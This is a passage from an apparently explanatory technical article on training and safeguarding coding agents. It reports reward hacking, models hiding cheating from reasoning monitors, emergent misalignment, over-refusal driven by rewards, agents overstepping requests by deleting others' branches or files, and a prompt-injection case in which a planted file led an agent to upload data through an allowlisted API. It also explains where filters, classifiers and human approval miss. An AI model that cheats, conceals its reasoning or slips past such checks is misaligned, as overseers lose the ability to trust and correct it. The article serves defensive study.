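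The developer can make the action more common in training by writing tasks that provoke it, such as one in which a colleague's branch blocks the repair. If the agent then deletes the branch in one run in ten, the deletion appears in 57% of groups. However, artificial tasks may share features that real ones lack, and the model may learn to behave well only when it recognises them. A barrier in the harness works without examples, which is a further advantage when an action is both rare and serious.

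### The reasoning stops showing the cheating

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This helps developers because a model that is about to alter the tests often writes that it will. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read this reasoning and detect reward hacking in its frontier models and in agents it runs internally.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model penalised for any reasoning that mentions cheating can learn to leave the cheating out of its reasoning and still cheat. The penalty falls on runs in which the model mentions the cheat and then carries it out. The model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the cheat or by not cheating, but if it stops cheating, it also loses the reward for passing the tests.

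Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the reward, though they have not always succeeded. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, described one failure in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An error exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed it in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes. The post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later scanned its own past training and found that graders had read the reasoning in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

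OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading the model's reasoning during training had probably done little harm. Graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and a measure of how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but describes damage that these checks would miss. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked down only those, that would be about 15 in every million episodes overall (the review misplaces a decimal point and gives 150). Training might then teach the model to omit such remarks without changing the overall measure. Whether so few episodes could do this depends on how much training OpenAI ran, which it keeps confidential. The review tentatively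 estimates a 3% chance that training suppressed such remarks.

Checking for such errors takes little effort. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward. That would have caught the 8% error with near certainty, but the smaller error only about 1% of the time. A developer can also use a program to alter only the reasoning in many episodes and check whether the reward changes.

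Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not protect it, because penalties on the model's answers can carry over to its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests this by penalising the word "detector" in the answer and measuring how often it appears in the reasoning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found hidden cheating even though nothing in the training rewarded concealment. Prompts that forbade cheating delayed and reduced it in all four models tested but did not prevent it, and the models' reasoning often hid or disguised the cheating. When the researchers asked one model about the tricks, it still identified them as cheating, yet it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

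The problem also appears in released models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that the model evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He expects monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions to keep catching specific sabotage attempts for now. A developer can still treat an admission in the reasoning as good evidence of cheating, but reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is much weaker evidence of honest work.

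### Cheating in training spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned reward hacking in the company's own production training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The models knew about the available hacks from their prompts or from synthetic documents in earlier training.

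Anthropic found that the wider misconduct fell substantially when it told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer goes against its instructions, so training may do less to reinforce a general tendency to break rules.

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on programming tasks with three exploitable flaws. When the prompt described the flaws and told the models not to exploit them, all four learned to do so anyway. When the models knew of the flaws only from synthetic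 documents, only the two Olmo models learned to exploit them.

The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In the document version, average misconduct across the tests was 10.0% and 12.8% in two training runs of the smaller Olmo model, and 5.7% and 6.3% in two runs of the larger. Most of this came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague, which the smaller model did in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in the other.

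Two comparisons suggest that the cheating may not be the only cause of the misconduct. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misconduct when given the same training with the flaws removed. In the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models, the synthetic documents raised misconduct before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not found. Golechha and colleagues also used a stricter judge than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's had counted gibberish and confusion as misconduct. Their results support Anthropic's finding that the effect can occur, but they don't show that a developer should expect it whenever a model learns to cheat.

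Their test of inoculation prompting was inconclusive because they trained the smaller Olmo model only once with each of six prompts. It learned to cheat fastest when the prompt asked it to and slowest when the prompt forbade it. The highest misconduct rates on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of the intended effect.

Inoculation can also hide misconduct from ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, using examples of bad behaviour such as insecure code. Models trained with an inoculation prompt behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when the test prompt resembled the one used in training. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could set off the misconduct.

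In reinforcement learning, unlike in this setup, a model learns from its own output. Dubiński and colleagues approximated that by training GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt, the model then showed misconduct in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer led to any misconduct. This is encouraging for inoculation, although the same change did not help Qwen3-32B.

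Adding harmless examples to the training data can also hide misbehavior. After training on a mixture that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o misbehaved in under 0.4% of answers to standard questions. When a prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. This is a particular concern for coding agents because their everyday work resembles the tasks on which they may have learned to cheat.

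Preventing the cheating may be the better remedy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies on a 7-billion-parameter model, and all brought cheating below 20%. Only two also preserved the model's performance on the real task: a fixed penalty for detected cheating, and removing cheating examples from the training data before reinforcement learning began. But both need a reliable way to recognise cheating.

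### The agent refuses too much

A reward can encourage over-refusal. Loye and colleagues compared their rubric with simple rewards, including one that gives the agent 1 point for refusing a harmful task without calling any tools, and 1 point for calling any tool on a harmless task. Since 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks were harmful, an agent that refused everything would earn 85% of the available reward.

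The harmless tasks may not correct this. If an agent refuses a harmless task 95% of the time, it refuses in all eight runs in 66% of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. Çağatan and Zhao saw a similar incentive to give up in a puzzle that deducted a point for every step. Their smaller models learned to walk into the water, partly because ending the episode early lost fewer points than wandering around.

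Qwen3-8B kept most of its tool-use score after training with the simple reward, but that score doesn't measure whether the agent refuses harmless requests that look risky. An agent might repair code well but refuse to delete its own temporary branch because the request contains the word "delete".

A developer also has to distinguish a model that refuses from one that is broken, like the GLM-4.7-Flash agents whose risk scores fell after training broke their output. Rewarding helpfulness more could correct over-refusal, but a model that can no longer call tools needs a different training setup.

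### Symptoms and checks

| Failure | Symptom | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent satisfies the measure but not the intent | Reward rises while the quality of the work stays flat or lags behind | Score the work with tests that training never used, and read a sample of complete runs |
| The unwanted action never appears in training | Training records few or no penalties, but the action occurs in use | Count the groups that contained the action, then try tasks designed to provoke it |
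| The reasoning hides the cheating | Reasoning looks clean while the actions still show cheating | Compare the reasoning with the actions, inspect what the reward receives, and alter the reasoning to see whether the reward moves |
| Cheating spreads to other misconduct | Standard tests look clean, but the model misbehaves on prompts that resemble its training | Repeat the tests with training-style prompts, and compare with a model trained on the same tasks without the flaws |
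| Over-refusal | Risk scores fall, and so does the share of legitimate work completed | Measure refusals on harmless tasks that look risky, and read the failures to separate refusals from broken output |

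## Stating rules and enforcing them in code

Training does little to discourage an action that almost never occurs during training, so a developer may also need a rule. An instruction such as "do not delete branches you did not create" works only if the model understands and follows it. A check in the harness enforces the same rule regardless of how the model interprets it, but someone has to define the rule using facts that a computer can look up.

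### How reliably models apply written rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation between a user and a chatbot along with a written policy, and asked which rules the conversation broke. Each of the 1,000 conversations came with three policies. The simplest averaged 16 independent rules, and the next averaged 29, including exceptions and conditions. The hardest averaged 33 and used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the policy. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases with the simplest policies, 35.3% with the next and 12.9% with the hardest.

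This is a strict standard, since one mistake among 16 rules fails the case. If errors on different rules were independent, scores of 54.0% with 16 rules and 35.3% with 29 would both mean about 96% accuracy per rule. The length of the policy could therefore explain most of the first drop. Models also often wrongly applied an exception because a single phrase matched its condition, overlooking context that ruled it out. The benchmark tests how well models judge finished conversations, so it does not show how often an agent breaks rules while working.

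Small guard models, which screen conversations for other systems, sometimes give verdicts that don't depend on the policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) found that changing the order of the rules lowered the accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a model trained for this job, from 81.7% to 74.2%. When they removed only the rule that a conversation had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict, DynaGuard changed its verdict in just 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. The models behind most coding agents are much larger and may do better, but a developer can run both tests on any model.

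### How many rules code can check

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. About 17% of the rules concerned only reasoning or communication, such as explaining a change before making it, which the operating system cannot check. Another 38% concerned the contents of files, and 29% concerned a single event, such as a command or a network connection. The remaining 16% concerned several events together, as in "run the full test suite before committing".

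Of the rules whose compliance code could observe, only 26% were ready to enforce, meaning they named every command and file the check would need. Another 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the full test suite. The other 9% depended on the current task, often on whether the user had approved something.

### From a sentence to a condition

The branch rule leaves open, among other things, whether "delete" covers only the copy on the programmer's computer or also the one on the shared server. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) specifies which Git commands count as destroying work. A forced switch to another branch counts, but a dry run or an ordinary switch does not. The user's permission doesn't affect whether a command counts, because whether to allow it is a separate decision.

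"You" could mean the agent in this session, its earlier sessions or every agent on the account. The rule presumably also has an exception for deletions that the user approves. With those choices made, the check might look like this:

```
check(action):
    branches = branches that the action would delete
    if branches cannot be determined:
        return BLOCK
    for each branch in branches:
        if creator(branch) is this agent:
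            continue
        if user approved deleting branch at its latest commit:
            continue
        return BLOCK
    return ALLOW
```

The check still allows the agent to delete a branch it created, even if a colleague has since added work to it. Deleting it follows the wording of the rule, but the programmer may not want that.

An agent that can supply the facts a check relies on can also bypass the check, even by mistake. Each fact therefore needs a source that the agent can't alter.

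| Fact | Suitable source | Unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Which branches the action would delete | The harness's own analysis of the command | The agent's description of the command |
| Who created the branch | A log that the harness writes when the agent creates a branch | The author's name on a commit, which whoever makes the commit can set |
| Which agent is acting | Credentials that the checking service verifies | A name in the request |
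| What the user approved | A confirmation screen outside the agent's control | The agent's summary, or text in a file |

Git does not record who created a branch, so the harness has to log this. The agent also needs its own account on the shared server. If it uses the programmer's account, the server's records won't show which branches are the agent's.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to one exact action and to the state of the system when the user saw it. Each approval works only once. If the colleague adds a commit after the programmer approves the deletion, the approval no longer counts, which is why the pseudocode refers to the latest commit.

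A missing fact can also change the result. Suppose an agent tries to delete a branch that has no entry in the log. A rule that blocks deletion when someone else created the branch would allow the deletion, but a rule that allows deletion only when the agent created the branch would block it. LEANGUARD blocks an action whenever a fact it needs is missing or malformed.

The settings that control the checks need to come from a trustworthy source as well. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read a project's settings only after the user agrees.

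### Forms of enforcement

A developer can enforce the branch rule in several ways, which differ in how much legitimate work they also prevent.

| Form | Applied to the branch rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Block the known deletion commands | Lets through anything that nobody listed |
| Allowlist | Allow only listed commands, none of which deletes a branch | Blocks legitimate work that nobody listed |
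| Permission per tool | Give the agent no tool for deleting branches | Treats the agent's own branches like a colleague's |
| Condition over history | Allow deletion if the log shows that the agent created the branch | Depends on complete and accurate records |
| Sandbox | Give the agent a separate copy of the repository | Also prevents permitted work on the shared server |

A harness that checks tool calls can check an agent's request to run a script but may miss the commands inside the script. ActPlane therefore enforces rules in the operating system, which handles every command and file access. One of its rules blocks commits until the project's tests have passed. The agent can write such rules itself because it has read the project and found the command that runs the tests. It can't weaken rules that the developer loaded before it started.

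On a test built from the instruction files, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included filtering prompts and checking tool calls. It slowed the agents' work by 1.9%. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that matches a command by name can miss other programs with the same effect.

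A sandbox limits what any command can reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network by default. Adding it reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work inside the boundary without asking. A process outside the sandbox still decides whether to sandbox each command, so a planted instruction or a careless approval can let a command run without the sandbox.

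Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, originally ran entirely in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and no component could grant exceptions. Users can also share a folder in a mode that lets the agent write files but not delete them. However, the isolation prevents a company's security software from inspecting what the agent does.

Cowork also had an allowlist of network destinations, which included Anthropic's API (the service through which programs use Claude) because Cowork can't work without it. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload other files through the API to an attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the API was on the allowlist.

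Anthropic concluded that allowing a destination grants every function the agent can reach through it, and added a check that accepts only requests with the session's own credentials. Similarly, if the developer lets the coding agent access the shared repository to fetch code, the agent may also be able to delete branches there unless its access token or the server prevents it.

### FORGE: rules about how an action came about

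Whether an action is acceptable can depend on what led to it. For example, emailing a summary to an outside address is harmless if the summary draws only on a public document, but it may be theft if the agent has read both a confidential file and an untrusted page with instructions to send the file's contents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system designed to tell such cases apart.

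FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it back and gathers the facts about the action, the verified identity of whoever is acting, and the linked events. It then applies rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. In simplified form, the rules for the email are:

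```
tainted(event)  if event is untrusted input
tainted(event)  if event depends on a tainted event
secret(event)   if event is sensitive input
secret(event)   if event depends on a secret event

deny(action)    if action sends data outside
                and tainted(action) and secret(action)
```

The second and fourth lines carry the labels through any number of steps, so the email inherits them from files that the agent read much earlier. A denial overrides any permission, and if no rule applies, FORGE follows a default that the developer chose. In one case study, the system stopped a coding agent from pushing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. The refusal included an explanation, so the agent could run the scans and try again.

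Palumbo and colleagues measured the downside on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool outputs. The agent used GPT-4o. In every version below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added safeguard | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
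|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The information-flow policy blocks consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted material. Many ordinary tasks involve reading such material, so the agent completed only a third of them. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and where the action's target came from. With this policy, the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks, and the policy stopped attacks about equally well.

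The tool filter, in which a model chooses the permitted tools based on the user's request, prevented most attacks and lost half as many tasks as the provenance policy. The provenance policy stopped about 3 more attacks in every 100 than the filter but lost 11 more tasks. A bank might accept that loss, but a programmer with a disposable test project probably wouldn't.

Enforcement can also help an agent finish its work. On τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although the agents had the policy in their prompts both with and without FORGE. The gains were concentrated in tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, which gave the agent a chance to correct it. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on the airline tasks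 with FORGE than without it.

The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are accurate. The rules also have to match what the developer wants. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but it may omit a condition, so the developer has to check the translation.

### LEANGUARD: proving that the checker is correct

The program that applies the rules can contain errors of its own. Sankar and colleagues wrote LEANGUARD in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs, and proved that its decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. LEANGUARD allows an action only if all of these hold:

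- at least one permission covers it
- it meets every requirement that applies
- no prohibition applies
- the checker can evaluate the relevant rules without an error

For the branch rule, the permission could let the agent delete branches in general. The requirement would limit this to branches that the agent created or whose deletion the user confirmed. A prohibition could protect the main branch whatever the user says. Rules can also depend on earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to read a record before changing it.

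Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench. LEANGUARD reduced the number of forbidden actions that changed something from at least 33, in 28 of 1,390 runs, to zero. When a blocked agent learned only that its action had not run, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. That is about 53 fewer completed tasks, which is more than the 28 runs that had a violation without LEANGUARD.

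When the agent also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint, success was 70.9%, close enough to the original figure that the difference could be chance. Agents with this feedback also repeated themselves less, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719.

In replays of finished runs, Lean could sometimes correct a blocked action without the model, for instance by sending a refund to the original payment method. It found a permitted version of the action for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong values, typically in 2 milliseconds.

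A test on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, shows that coarser permissions can block ordinary work as well as attacks. The agents could read the customer's records but had no permission to change anything. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Among telecom tasks, few of which required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct injections fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Read-only access can therefore protect an agent that only looks things up with little effect on its work, but it would keep an agent that has to repair code from doing its job.

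The proof does not establish that the facts are accurate or that the written policy was correctly translated into rules. In the τ²-bench experiments, a model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. LEANGUARD also does not check the agent's replies. With the guard, attacks aimed at producing harmful text still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without it.

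### What a filter can enforce in principle

A filter can stop an agent from taking an action but can't make it take one. An agent breaks the branch rule the moment it deletes the colleague's branch, and a filter with the right information can block the deletion. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. Every run that violates it does so by some finite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that works by watching a program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties.

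*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents, whose actions are often irreversible. One example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A run without a confirmation never definitely breaks this rule, because the confirmation could still come. If the filter allows the payment, it can't take the money back or force the agent to confirm. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the agent would have confirmed. A monitor that could hold the payment and release it together with the confirmation would solve the problem, but a filter has to decide on each action as it comes.

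Developers can sometimes rewrite a rule to make it enforceable. For example, a filter can't ensure that the agent tells the colleague after deleting a branch, but it can block the deletion until the agent has told the colleague. However the rule is written, a filter can't ensure that the agent repairs the code, because an agent that does nothing breaks no safety property.

Rules written in a very flexible language can also be hard to check. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Simpler languages avoid this problem and can still express a spending cap for each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

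These results assume that the filter has correct facts. Enforcing a rule against emailing personal information to strangers requires judging what is personal, and a model that judges this will sometimes be wrong. The information available to a judge determines the lowest possible false alarm rate for each miss rate, and combining judges that use the same information cannot lower it. Misses also accumulate over a long run. If a judge misses 5% of unwanted actions, its errors are independent, and an agent attempts ten such actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%.

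Ray tested 23 model judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them from attackers. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge had to block everything, mainly because the sample was small. He used about half of the attacks to set each threshold, and with 18 examples the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 19, or 5.3%, however good the judge is. With a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions. To guarantee a low miss rate without blocking so many acceptable instructions, a developer needs many more examples of violations as well as a good judge.

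Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a filter and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. This difference doesn't appear in records of unfiltered runs, so the developer has to test the agent with the filter on.

In 949 such runs, a strict filter blocked 78% of the agent's calls and cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, while completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter filter blocked 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged. Successful attacks fell to 3.2% with this filter, but that drop could have been due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 pairs of runs, the strict filter prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the filter was on.

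## Letting classifiers and people approve actions

The same deletion may be acceptable after one message and unwanted after another, so a fixed rule about deletions will sometimes be wrong. If a programmer writes "tidy up the repository", for example, code can look up who created a branch but can't tell whether the programmer meant to include it. A developer can have a person approve or refuse each action, or have a classifier read the conversation and make the same judgement.

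Agents overstep more when the user leaves the limits unstated. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and counted how often they did more than the request covered, such as deleting unrelated files. When the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code never overstepped. With only that statement removed, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios. Users rarely write out such limits, so both the agent and whoever checks it have to infer them.

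### How auto mode reaches a decision

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier makes this judgement. The mode appeared in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Anthropic made it the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. It is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

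Many actions never reach the classifier. The harness first applies any fixed rules written by the user or company. These rules can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. The harness then allows actions that only read, such as searching files, and most edits inside the project folder. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

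While auto mode is on, the harness suspends the user's broad permission rules and sends the commands they cover to the classifier. Users who were tired of prompts had often allowed every command that runs code in a language such as Python, which in effect allows almost anything. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, still apply.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier that the user implicitly agreed to something. It also removes tool output, where planted instructions usually arrive. A separate check scans that output and adds a warning for the agent if it looks like an attack.

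When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool output, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest unwanted actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the chosen version can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

The classifier's instructions describe the systems it can trust and list the actions to block and the exceptions. The classifier must judge what a command would do, however the agent has worded or packaged it. The March defaults, quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), blocked deleting branches on the shared server and pushing changes straight to the main branch. The current defaults allow most pushes to the main branch. They still block the agent from deleting a stored resource that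 it didn't create and the user didn't name, which seems to cover the colleague's branch.

They also block disabling a security test, such as a test of access control. But ordinary edits in the project folder skip the classifier, so this rule presumably helps only when the agent changes the test another way, such as through a shell command.

In the first of the two review stages, the fast filter outputs a single word, "block" or "allow", and the harness runs any action it allows. If the filter outputs "block", the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewing model in March, and Sonnet 5 is now the default.

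When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal instead of a result, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary approval prompts again. The March version ended unattended runs at that point because there was nobody to prompt. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

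A user can lift many blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval has to be specific. "You can force-push" (overwrite the history on the shared server) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Users can also add limits. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes it would otherwise allow. However, it finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so a limit can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

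### Why the slower check adds misses

Anthropic published error rates for the March version on three sets of actions. These included real tool calls by its employees and synthetic attempts to send private data to an outside address.

| Actions tested | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
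| 1,000 synthetic cases | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if a fast filter flags it and a slower check then rejects it. The slower check never reviews actions the filter allowed, so it can't catch any that the filter missed. It can only release a flagged action, which removes a false alarm if the action was acceptable and adds a miss if it wasn't.

The table implies that the slower check released about 95% of the acceptable actions that the filter had flagged, and about 11% of the overeager ones. The check therefore distinguishes the two fairly well, removing nearly all the false alarms but adding some misses.

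In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. When one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes awaiting review), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite history on the shared server. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The synthetic cases were probably easier because a conversation seldom contains anything resembling consent to sending private data to a stranger.

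The 17% is based on only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also describes an older version, with the March rules and an older model. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested that version on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

### Why most blocks are mistaken

Most blocks are mistaken when unwanted actions are rare, as in the earlier example of 10,000 actions. If one in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier is unwanted, 100,000 actions include 100 unwanted ones, and the March rates give:

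- Correct blocks: 0.83 × 100 = 83
- Misses: 0.17 × 100 = 17
- False alarms: 0.004 × 99,900 ≈ 400

Only 83 of the 483 blocks are justified, or about one in six. In general, if b is the share of actions that are unwanted (the base rate), m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of blocks that are justified = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

If one action in 10,000 is unwanted, only about one in 49 of the same classifier's blocks is correct. A developer therefore needs an estimate of the base rate of unwanted actions to know how likely a block is to be correct, and the published error rates don't include one.

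The number of blocks is also poor evidence that a classifier is working. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, reports that the software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. The article presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 reviewed actions, all acceptable, has a 10% chance of at least one block.

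### Moving the threshold

A classifier's threshold is how suspicious an action must look before the classifier blocks it. Lowering the threshold blocks more unwanted actions but also more acceptable ones. Auto mode's stages use different instructions rather than two settings of one threshold, but their error rates show the same trade-off. The options compare as follows for the same 100,000 actions.

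| Setting | Unwanted actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed | False alarms | Justified blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | no blocks |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | 400 | 1 in 6 |
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 7 | 8,490 | 1 in 92 |
| Block everything | 100 | 0 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |

Using the fast filter alone would stop about ten more unwanted actions and cause about 8,100 more false alarms, or nearly 800 for each additional action stopped. If a false alarm wastes one minute, that is 13 hours of delay for each additional unwanted action stopped. This delay is far too long to save a temporary file but well worth it to save a production database, so a single threshold for both is a poor choice. Anthropic now says that in auto mode the classifier should never approve sending data outside, even if the user requests it.

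False alarms are less disruptive in auto mode than they would be if each one ended the session, because the agent can usually find another way to do the work. But retries give an unwanted action more chances to get through, so auto mode limits the number of blocks.

Better information can reduce the classifier's false alarms without increasing its misses, or the reverse. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the shared repositories already connected to it, so it may block an ordinary upload to the company's own storage. Anthropic's *auto mode config* explains how a company can list its trusted repositories, storage and domains to prevent these false alarms. To reduce misses, the harness now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and gives the classifier the result.

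Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic added information of this kind. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new version of the classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic gave no false alarm rates for this comparison, so stricter blocking may explain some of the gain.

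### How closely people check

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands and edits. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to its August figures. Anthropic attributes these high rates largely to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests pay less attention to each.

However, a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one action in 1,000 is unwanted, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of actions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything automatically. But someone can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which makes the rates for plans and actions hard to compare.

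Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. Of the respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A programmer who would notice an altered test in the finished code may therefore still approve the deletion of a colleague's branch without checking it closely.

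Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action. The respondents came from LinkedIn, personal referrals and a paid survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

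Some prompts are hard to judge even when the user pays full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves every command in the script.

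### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic compared the two directly in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research company. Each tester worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the classifier the same commands.

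The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Readers can calculate how much their decisions overlapped from the published counts.

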